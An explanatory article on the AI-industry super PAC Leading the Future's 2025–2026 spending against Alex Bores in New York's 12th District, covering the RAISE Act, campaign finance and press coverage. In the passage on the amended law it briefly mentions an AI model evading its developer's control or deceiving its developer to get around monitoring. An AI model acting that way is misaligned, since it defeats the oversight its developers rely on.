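# Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in New York's 12th District, 2025–2026

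## The RAISE Act, the open seat and the super PAC

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026 in New York's 12th congressional district (NY-12), a Manhattan seat that Jerrold Nadler was leaving. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), a state law that puts safety duties on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future, a political spending network funded by AI investors and executives, made him its first target. Groups partly funded by the AI company Anthropic then spent more to support him than Leading the Future spent against him. Bores finished second in the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act.

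### The RAISE Act

Bores took up AI safety in 2024. By then the Biden administration had secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, but Bores saw little prospect that Washington would make them binding, as he explained in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). He partnered with Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn state senator who had already passed technology laws over the industry's objections. Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the RAISE Act in March 2025, and both chambers passed an amended text that June by wide margins.

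The law deals with disasters rather than everyday harms. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's AI model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

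Only "large developers" had duties under this text, meaning companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train "frontier models". A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, though some smaller models that learned from a frontier model's output also counted. Before deploying such a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, which most press accounts call the "safety plan", and publish it with redactions. The protocol had to describe the protections against critical harm, the cybersecurity around the model and the tests for dangerous capabilities, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer could not deploy the model if doing so would still create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

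The developer also had to report any "safety incident" to the state attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. An incident could qualify without hurting anyone. For example, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The attorney general could sue over violations, but private citizens could not.

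The bill was even stricter when Gounardes introduced it. The first printing, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) of March, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, and barred them from punishing employees who warned of serious risks. Bores listed both protections when he described the bill to City & State (2025) that month. Neither was in the version put to a vote in June. Bores had repeatedly revised the bill with contacts in the AI industry, to the dismay of some allies, and audits were among the requirements that the industry most disliked. The audits had therefore been removed before the governor's office began to negotiate, although some press accounts still list them in the bill that passed.

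In New York, the governor and the legislature can agree on changes to a bill that has already passed, through a process called "chapter amendments", Bores told Tech Brew (2025). This gave Governor Kathy Hochul an alternative to signing the bill as passed or vetoing it. In December 2025 she sent back a draft that replaced the whole text of the RAISE Act with a near copy of SB 53, California's new AI transparency law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The American Prospect noted recent fundraisers for Hochul by the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and by the industry association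 Tech:NYC, though their timing does not establish why she acted.

The New York sponsors restored the 72-hour reporting deadline and the duty to report an incident on reasonable belief that it has occurred, and they obtained a new state office to oversee the law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). California gives companies 15 days to report, and only once an incident has definitely happened. The sponsors gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and the computing-cost test for which companies the law covers. That test would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, including some in China.

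Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025. It still had the June text, including the computing-cost thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The compromise followed as a separate act, which the legislature finished passing on March 11, 2026 and Hochul signed on March 27, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. This second act, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), replaces the earlier article with a new one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main terms changed as follows.

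| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended law, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with over $100 million in training compute | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
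| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying unsafe models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the attorney general | 72 hours, to the attorney general and homeland security division | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
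| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of training compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |

Some of these changes widened the law. The casualty threshold for a catastrophe fell by about half, and the law now lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe can happen. Large developers must also send the new office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. But the definition of a reportable incident narrowed. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, or if the case fits another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

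The biggest loss in the final law is the deployment ban. A company must still publish a detailed safety framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks it, but the company decides how strict it is. Gounardes tried to fix this in May 2026 with a bill to set minimum standards, which the New York State Senate (2026) listed as in committee. Bores discussed the law the same month in the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026), an interview with a panel of journalists. He called it weaker than the bill that passed, and weaker still than his earlier versions. He also said it was the strongest AI safety law in the country, and that he was "embarrassed by that fact on behalf of the country".

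According to *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026), Leading the Future opposed Bores's original proposal but accepted the modified law. The super PAC continued to oppose Bores.

### The open seat

Nadler announced his retirement in September 2025, after more than three decades in Congress. His district runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, WYSU (2026) reported. It is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary in effect decides who wins the seat. New York's primaries are closed, so only registered Democrats could vote in this one. The district's boundaries date from 2022, when redistricting put the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side into one seat.

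An open seat of this kind is rare, and at one stage nearly 20 people were running, by the count of West Side Rag, a neighborhood news site. Four of them shared the stage at the debate that Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*, covered:

- Micah Lasher, an Assembly member and former aide to Nadler, who had Nadler's endorsement
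- Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of President John F. Kennedy
- George Conway, a prominent critic of President Trump (and not the venture capitalist of the same surname)
- Bores himself

Bores, who was 35 in the campaign's early months, grew up in Manhattan and worked from 2014 to 2019 at the data analytics company Palantir, a job that opponents would use against him. He later earned a master's degree in computer science and worked at technology start-ups. He was elected to the Assembly in 2022 after winning the primary by fewer than 500 votes.

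The district suited a group that wanted other politicians to notice, because few places in the United States have more journalists. But Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told Brown and colleagues that it was an odd district for Trump-friendly donors to invest in because it is so liberal. Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, so a defeat for Bores would not necessarily send an opponent of AI regulation to Washington.

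### Leading the Future

US law lets a person give only a few thousand dollars directly to a candidate for Congress. A super PAC (political action committee) may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, so a donor can use one to put millions behind the same candidate or against a rival. The super PAC may not give anything to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, so the candidate who benefits has no say in what the ads are about. Uncoordinated spending to support or oppose a candidate is called an "independent expenditure", and the super PAC must report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

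Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway, and OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman with his wife Anna. Contributions in 2026 included $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans.

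The Brockmans gave their own money, and press accounts do not list OpenAI itself among the donors. Headlines about "OpenAI" spending against Bores blur the distinction between a gift from the company's president and one from the company. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, did talk with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the launch, and he advised Brockman on his political spending. Anthropic was more directly involved on the other side, as the company itself gave $20 million to the rival network, Public First.

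Two political consultants, one from each party, run Leading the Future. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Josh Vlasto was chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the former Democratic governor of New York, and has also been a spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, which spent against politicians skeptical of cryptocurrency in the 2024 elections, including Sherrod Brown of Ohio, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, who lost his seat. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which advocates for AI safeguards, argued in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* that this scared Democrats away from opposing the crypto industry, and that Leading the Future wanted the same effect for AI.

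The network has a separate arm for each party's primaries, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, handles advocacy. Think Big paid for the ads against Bores. Leading the Future began with California, Illinois, Ohio and New York, where legislators were writing AI bills.

Leading the Future says that it supports AI regulation but that Congress should write it. When it named Bores as its first target in November 2025, its statement, quoted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, counted the RAISE Act among the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that it argued hold back American AI and help China. The complaint about a patchwork has some substance. The act applies to any covered model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a Californian developer with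 customers there has to follow both states' laws, with two incident deadlines and two regulators. A company can cope with two similar laws by following the stricter one, but that becomes harder with dozens of laws that each have their own definitions. The same argument may explain why the network could tolerate the amended act, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's.

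But no national law existed. President Trump had proposed a framework with federal preemption, under which national rules would override state laws on the same subject, but Brown and colleagues found little movement in Congress toward passing one as late as June 2026. Until Congress acted, blocking the states would leave the largest developers with few binding safety rules. Some of the network's donors had also fought the RAISE Act itself in Albany. Andreessen Horowitz was among its opponents in the autumn of 2025, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

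Bores told the New York Editorial Board that most AI regulation belongs at the federal level, and that if Leading the Future truly wanted a national framework it would support him, because his platform included one. He disagreed with the group about what states should be allowed to do. He argued that before Congress acts, states can move faster and try out rules that it might later adopt, and that once a federal law passed, they should in most cases remain free to go further.

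## The money spent against Bores and for him

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, after the RAISE Act passed but before Hochul signed it. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, the consultants who run the network, accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to a CNBC story that Newsio reposted as *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*. They complained of a patchwork of state laws and argued that bills like his would expose users to foreign manipulation and undermine national security.

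In *Alex Bores* (2026), an essay for The Nation, Bores wrote that he had learned a day earlier that Leading the Future planned to spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later, the group pledged at least $10 million. Its whole network had commitments of little more than $100 million, so some reports that called the effort "multibillion-dollar" cannot be right.

### From donors to ads

Donors gave to Leading the Future, the network's main super PAC. It transferred money to Think Big, which paid a company for the ads. Leading the Future reported no independent expenditures of its own.

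The Brockmans gave their $25 million in September 2025, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave their $50 million half in August 2025 and half in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of political spending. Leading the Future passed $5 million to Think Big before the end of 2025, according to the news site NOTUS, and Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000 directly. By late April 2026, Leading the Future had transferred a total of $10 million to Think Big, according to the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that monitors election spending. It transferred another $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Think Big also used this money in other Democratic races.

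The size of the whole fund is less certain. The network announced that it raised $125 million in 2025, but this included money raised by nonprofits, which do not have to name their donors. The main super PAC reported raising $50.3 million that year. Leading the Future (2026) reported another $25.2 million for the first quarter of 2026, with $51.1 million left at the end of March. The Campaign Legal Center also put the total at over $125 million, but its list of donors appears to count the Andreessen and Horowitz money twice, once under the two men's names and once under their firm's.

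On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC about Think Big's payments to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Think Big had by then spent about $6.7 million across all its races and reported paying 96.8% of it to Lantern. Lantern had registered in Delaware two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Its address is a private mailbox service in Nevada, and it has no website and no other known client. Think Big nevertheless listed it as the supplier of polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, paid nearly all of its money to another company with a Nevada mailbox, which had registered in Delaware on the same day as Lantern.

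Federal law requires a super PAC to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee may name its main contractor and leave out the subcontractors. The FEC relied on the fact that the contractor in that case was separate from the committee, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argued that Lantern meets none of these conditions and exists to pass payments to the firms that do the work, so Think Big should have named those firms. Their names would help outsiders check for illegal coordination, which can happen when a campaign and a super PAC share a contractor.

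The evidence is circumstantial, since the complaint does not identify who owns or runs Lantern. The FEC also has a mixed record on similar cases. It settled with the 1996 Senate campaign of Louis "Woody" Jenkins, who had paid a phone-bank company through his media firm to hide the company's link to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners who had voted to dismiss a complaint against MAGA PAC argued that the duty applies only when the first company is a mere conduit. On that reading, showing that Lantern had only one client would not be enough.

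### The ads and the Palantir dispute

Think Big's first ad, in December 2025, attacked Bores over AI regulation, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. An early ad warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

The second ad, in January 2026, was about Palantir. Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE" and "powering their deportations". Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, is a longtime Palantir client. Think Big had already spent $326,000 on this ad, compared with nearly $120,000 on the first, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). In *How allies of AI are ramping up their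 political donations*, CNN's David Wright quoted similar lines from an ad, including "ICE is powered by Bores' tech."

Leading the Future had an obvious reason to change the subject from AI regulation to ICE. In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers surveyed supported the RAISE Act (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). ICE was deeply unpopular with Manhattan Democrats, and federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis. Most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish the agency.

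The attack was awkward because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission rather than to Think Big. Filings support this, listing $250,000 from Lonsdale's company to American Mission, but both affiliates got most of their money from Leading the Future. The ads also began to irk some Palantir employees, according to Fast Company's *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

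Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and to television stations, calling the ad's claims "false and defamatory". Think Big kept running it. Vlasto demanded that Bores disclose everything he had worked on at Palantir, including whether ICE had used any of it, although the ad had already stated as fact that ICE had.

Bores joined Palantir as a data scientist in November 2014. When he quit in March 2019, he was one of the few people in charge of its federal government work, according to City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026). Palantir worked for ICE throughout that time. Bores said he never worked on the ICE contract, only on contracts with other agencies, including the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs. His campaign added that he had refused a government request to include immigration work in the Justice Department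 contract. It also said a database system covered by his 2018 patent had helped that department read banks' loan records and had not been used for ICE. Even without these statements from his side, the overlap in dates shows only that he worked for a company that served ICE, which is much less than the ad claimed.

Bores's account of why he left Palantir has more gaps. In 2022 he said, "I quit when they made the decision to renew without putting in safeguards". The renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left. His spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, said he had expected it. But The Intercept had reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation arm could use Palantir's system, although the company had said it would not work with that arm. Bores stayed until 2019 and had another job lined up when he left. He gave no details of how he had objected inside the company, beyond conversations with colleagues.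 But Cass said he gave up an offer of stock options and declined to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (February 2026) reported a complaint about comments Bores had allegedly made while working at Palantir, and conflicting accounts of the circumstances in which he left. Bores disputed the reporting. If he had other reasons for leaving, his claim to have quit on principle would be weaker, but this would not support the claim that he had built technology for deportations.

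### Whether the aim was to "make an example" of him

Bores wrote in The Nation that the super PAC's founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him, but he did not say when or where. In other accounts the words come from Bores, his supporters or journalists. TechCrunch's *AI companies are spending millions* quotes him as saying, "They're targeting me to make an example of me." Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded ads for Bores, blamed "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates", although OpenAI itself was not a known donor. The New York Times used the phrase as its own description in May 2026, without quotation marks.

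Moffatt and Vlasto attack Bores's law, his record and his funders in their published statements to CNBC, City & State, NOTUS and the Associated Press, but they don't use the phrase in any of them. It is therefore safer to attribute it to others describing the PAC's motive than to the PAC's leaders.

The motive is plausible. Leading the Future says its mission includes opposing people who support policies that it thinks stifle innovation. According to Citation Needed, it had spent money on 50 races by the autumn of 2026. It spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, virtually all of it against Bores, and in every other race it supported a candidate. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would probably have little influence on AI law, and that a major aim of the super PACs on both sides was to send a message to other candidates.

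Bores also offered another possible explanation, that the industry had reason to keep him in particular out of Congress because he understood the technology and had already got an AI law through one legislature. Both motives could have applied, and the spending figures are consistent with either.

### The money for Bores

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead the Public First network, which opposes Leading the Future. Carson told NOTUS that the goal was to reassure candidates who might otherwise avoid AI policy: "You don't need to fear that the Death Star is gonna show up". The network planned to raise $50 million, half of what Leading the Future had pledged.

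Like its rival, Public First has a separate super PAC for each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. A third, Public First PAC, gives to both sides, and the nonprofit Public First Action can also move money to the super PACs. Most of the support for Bores came through Jobs and Democracy PAC. In the second quarter of 2026, that PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC, Axios reported.

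Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. According to Anthropic, the gift could not be used for federal election activity, which would rule out ads for Bores. Carson denied that his group was a tool of Anthropic. He told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.

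If both statements are accurate, Public First Action had enough other money to cover what it sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC. But Anthropic's gift, even if restricted, could have helped the election campaign indirectly by paying for the nonprofit's other work and leaving more of the unrestricted donations for elections. Outsiders cannot trace this, because the nonprofit does not have to disclose its donors.

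Anthropic's staff also gave their own money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated $1 million to Public First. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Employees of Google and OpenAI contributed too, so Carson was right that the network had other donors, but people at Anthropic did help fund the PAC that backed Bores. Bores's rivals used the connection against him in debates.

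Several other groups joined in:

- Larsen, who is also an investor in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million. His super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent nearly $2 million for Bores by the eve of the primary, NPR reported.
- DREAM NYC, another super PAC, had disclosed only one donor, an Anthropic employee who gave $50,000.
- Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers, also had money from teachers' and professors' unions and the Working Families Party. It was far smaller than the Public First network, with less than $400,000 on hand at the end of June.

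Think Big was already running ads in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's gift, and in early 2026 Public First told CNN that it had not formally decided whom to support. These dates contradict a Leading the Future spokesperson, who told Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war.

### Spending on each side

The table gives running totals, not separate payments. A dash means the source gives no figure for that side. Two of the later figures come from The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) and from Guardrails Alliance (2026), which published a map of AI-linked election spending.

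| Date | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | About $445,000 | – | City & State |
| February 13 | More than $1 million | – | Bloomberg Government |
| End of April | More than $2.4 million | – | Campaign Legal Center |
| May | $2.86 million | $4.16 million | Guardrails Alliance, from FEC data |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million | Brown and colleagues |
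| After the June 23 primary | $8.2 million | About $19 million | Citation Needed for the first figure; The Verge's combined total of $27 million, less that sum, for the second |

Supporters of Bores had overtaken his opponents in spending by May. Nearly two-thirds of the money spent against him came after that month's count, so voters saw most of the paid attacks in the last weeks of the race.

Totals of the spending for Bores differ mainly because they cover different groups. Jobs and Democracy PAC alone spent about $13.1 million. The Public First network as a whole spent about $15 million, and all the AI-linked groups on his side, including Larsen's super PAC and smaller ones, spent $19.3 million. On the day of the primary, Leading the Future put the total at $21 million across five super PACs. Some counts also include ads against his rivals, which the FEC lists under the rival's name.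 NPR's figure of more than $15 million, from the day before the primary, is similar to the Public First total but combines spending for and against Bores.

All of the money counted against Bores went through Think Big. It came to about $8.15 million, $1.85 million less than the minimum Leading the Future had pledged. Costs left out of this total could explain part of the gap. Think Big had reported $1.7 million in operating costs across all its races by the end of April, and the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without reporting them to the FEC as independent expenditures. How much of those operating costs or the nonprofit's spending, if any, went toward defeating Bores is not public. Neither side's total includes money without a link to AI, such as former mayor Michael Bloomberg's spending for Lasher.

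## AI safety as a campaign theme, and how the press covered it

Bores had planned to run on AI regulation before anyone attacked him for it. Nguyen's *AI tried to bury this politician* (2026), a story in The Verge, quotes his spokesperson, Alyssa Cass, as saying the campaign had thought it would take "a lot of work to make this a salient issue". She said Leading the Future then did much of that work for them.

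### Bores's message

Bores entered the race in October 2025 with a launch video that opened with baby monitor footage, and he said his three-month-old son was a big part of why he was running. He also ran on his technical training. In *NY Assemblyman Alex Bores ’13, Architect of AI Regulation Bill*, a Cornell Daily Sun interview from late that year, he said he was the first Democrat elected at any level in New York State with a computer science degree, "a fact I find 10 percent cool and 90 percent horrifying". He wanted a national law like the RAISE Act and more money for the AI safety body that President Biden had set up. He also promised to refuse donations from corporate PACs, though the pledge did not cover super PAC spending on his behalf.

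Bores admitted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, a March 2026 Politico Magazine article, that Leading the Future's announcement in November had rattled him at first. In public he treated it as free advertising. At a workshop on AI and journalism the day the news came out, he said he appreciated how open the group was about its reasons and added, "I just basically forward that to my constituents". The progressive news site Common Dreams reported his reply that if the donors were scared of being regulated by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". He told WIRED the same month that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership in raising up the issue", a remark that City & State later quoted.

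Bores also turned the attack into a fundraising appeal, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported from federal filings that his campaign raised $2.2 million in 2025. Around $420,000 came in the last quarter from donors affiliated with AI safety groups, and another $364,000 from employees of major AI labs. Together that is more than a third of the year's total. It is hard to tell how much of this money the attack brought in, because people who worked on AI safety already had a reason to support Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act.

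Leading the Future could use the same donations against him. Josh Vlasto described Bores as part of a "doomer" ecosystem, which he linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which some members fear that AI could threaten human survival. Bores replied that many people in the industry "want reasonable regulations".

His platform for Congress, released in February 2026, was much broader than the RAISE Act. Besides disasters, it covered subjects closer to voters' own lives:

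- For children, age checks and parental consent for AI tools, and safety requirements for chatbots
- A national data privacy law and penalties for malicious deepfakes
- Protection for residents from higher electricity rates caused by data centers, with companies paying for upgrades to the grid
- Reports from companies on how AI was changing their workforce, and tax incentives for retraining

For the most powerful models, he proposed independent safety testing, mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents and common standards with allied countries. The testing would have restored some of the outside scrutiny he gave up in Albany when he dropped the yearly audits. He had also called deepfakes a "solvable problem" in an interview (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a 'solvable problem'*), and his solution was C2PA, a free technical standard for attaching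 a record of origin to an image or video.

In April Bores added details of an "AI dividend", which the government would pay directly to Americans if AI displaced workers on a large scale (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, 2026). The money would come from a tax on AI use, public stakes in the leading AI companies, and changes to tax rules that reward investment in AI "when it leads to less work". Some of it would also fund job training and government oversight of AI. Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. He pointed out that AI companies talked about replacing human labor, and said that if they would not support a plan like his, their own ideas about sharing the wealth were "window dressing".

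By May, the campaign had become more about AI than Bores had intended. According to Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026), he said he had not entered the race to make a point about AI alone, but "if that's what we're going to fight on, happy to do that". That month he challenged Leading the Future to a public debate and let it choose the moderator and its own speaker. The Verge's *Heated rivalry, AI super PAC edition* (2026) reported that the group declined to comment on the challenge.

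### The race as a test for other politicians

A week before the primary, Bores argued in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (The Nation, 2026) that if attack ads could defeat a candidate before he reached Congress, a "chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. Politicians would avoid the issue of AI, he wrote, and he claimed that Democratic leaders were already telling candidates in competitive races to do so. He wrote that a win would show politicians that a candidate could run on AI regulation and survive the spending. He called Leading the Future's money "in its way, a credential" and recalled Franklin Roosevelt's 1936 speech welcoming the hatred of the "economic royalists".

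The argument depends on how other politicians would interpret the result, and the essay left out two facts they would probably notice. It did not mention that Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act, or mention Anthropic, Chris Larsen or the Public First network, although groups on Bores's side had by then outspent Leading the Future. A win with that much help would have been less encouraging to a candidate who could not count on a friendly super PAC. Bores wrote that the only answer to organized money was "organized people", although well-funded groups were also supporting him.

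Bores also gave a more practical reason why his election would matter. In *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026), he said he would arrive in Congress with "a huge megaphone" on AI and could show other members how to take a stand on a popular issue. This was a better argument for choosing him over Lasher, because it rested on his technical knowledge and fame rather than on a disagreement about the law.

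Bores had predicted in the essay that his defeat would frighten other politicians. After he lost, he instead said in his primary-night statement that the AI donors had "learned just how ready people are to push back".

### The rivals' answer

The first televised debate, on June 4, opened with a question about protecting jobs from AI. Lasher used his answer to attack Bores within 30 seconds. He said Bores wanted to tell voters only "half the story" by talking about the AI money against him but leaving out Anthropic and the "crypto billionaire" Larsen, according to ABC News' *Democrats spar over big tech during debate for coveted congressional district* (2026). Lasher also brought up Bores's "A" rating from a pro-cryptocurrency group. Afterwards, he told reporters that Bores had done a very good job of "perpetrating a fraud on the voters", City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at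 NY-12 debate* (2026) reported.

Schlossberg objected to Bores's proposed regulation as well as the money. He called it "a dream come true" for technology companies, saying it would give them too much control. In another exchange, quoted by Brown and colleagues, he told Bores that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" that had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors.

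Bores first responded by comparing his rivals to Republicans, saying, "The Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party." The broadcast went to a commercial break before he could answer one of the attacks, and three of the five commercials were about him. At the next debate, on June 9, he again faced the most sustained criticism, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026). He said at that debate that he had worked with state Attorney General Letitia James on stricter cryptocurrency rules, and that Lasher's consultants had designed the attack as a distraction.

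In a statement to the Associated Press, Bores said, "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another". He said one side wanted to regulate the powerful and the other did not, and he listed teachers, technology workers and progressive activists among his supporters. Brad Carson of Public First described the fight as one between "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

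Lasher was right about the omission and, if anything, understated it, since he put Anthropic's spending at $1 million when outside groups had already spent more than $6.3 million for Bores. But the money does not show that Bores was acting on Anthropic's behalf. He had written and passed the RAISE Act before Public First existed, and his platform included outside testing and new taxes that would have applied to Anthropic too. The support could still have influenced him in office, which is a reasonable concern about any candidate with a large benefactor. Lasher also had one in former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who was behind one of the outside groups that had together spent more than $7.5 million for Lasher by the time of the debate.

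Bores was right that the two super PAC networks disagreed about policy, which Schlossberg's phrase "civil war" leaves out. But "one ideology versus another" does not describe the choice between Bores and Lasher, who had both supported the same law. Carson wanted Bores to win, but a week before the primary he called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way."

### How the story changed

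The first reports, in November 2025, were about an industry targeting a lawmaker. Bores had a response ready, and by thanking the super PAC he turned the story into one about an attack that might backfire.

In January and February 2026, City & State and Bloomberg looked into Bores's years at Palantir. Their reporting tested his claim that he had quit on principle, which was fair to examine regardless of who was paying for the ads. He later responded to Bloomberg's article in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026). He denied that he had faced a sexual harassment claim or had left because of one. By his account, a colleague had objected when he retold a story from a client's presentation, and human resources dropped the matter after one conversation. He blamed Palantir executives for the article.

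Press coverage then shifted as money came in on Bores's side. On February 13, Bloomberg Government described him as a target of the AI industry. Six days later, when a group backed by Anthropic began spending $450,000 to support him, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) called the district "the first battleground for rival AI companies".

Politico Magazine's March article covered the new money but focused on the warning to other politicians. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator in a group of about 20 state lawmakers who work on technology, said that members were watching the race and were "all pretty nervous", but that pressure from the industry had made them more willing to help one another. The article identified Lasher as a former Nadler aide but did not mention his support for the RAISE Act, which could have shown readers that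 supporting the act was not enough to make a candidate a target.

Klein's interview in April gave Bores more room to explain his ideas than most House candidates get. Klein said he did not want to live in a world where the AI industry could destroy anyone who tried to regulate it. But in his introduction he did not mention the groups spending money for Bores, and he counted a Palantir co-founder among Leading the Future's largest donors, although the co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was known to have given far less than the main donors. Klein did notice that Bores was not against AI, and so not a "pure A.I. backlash candidate," which simpler versions of the story missed.

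Nguyen wrote that by May, The New Yorker, The New York Times and Politico were covering the race as part of the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. This became the standard account in June. The same Associated Press story ran under the headline *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) and, in Fortune, under one about OpenAI's backers trying to "destroy" a legislator and Anthropic spending to "rescue" him. The headlines presented Bores as a bystander and a victim, respectively. The article itself was more careful, reporting that Anthropic had only partly funded the groups supporting Bores and, near the end, that Lasher had supported his law.

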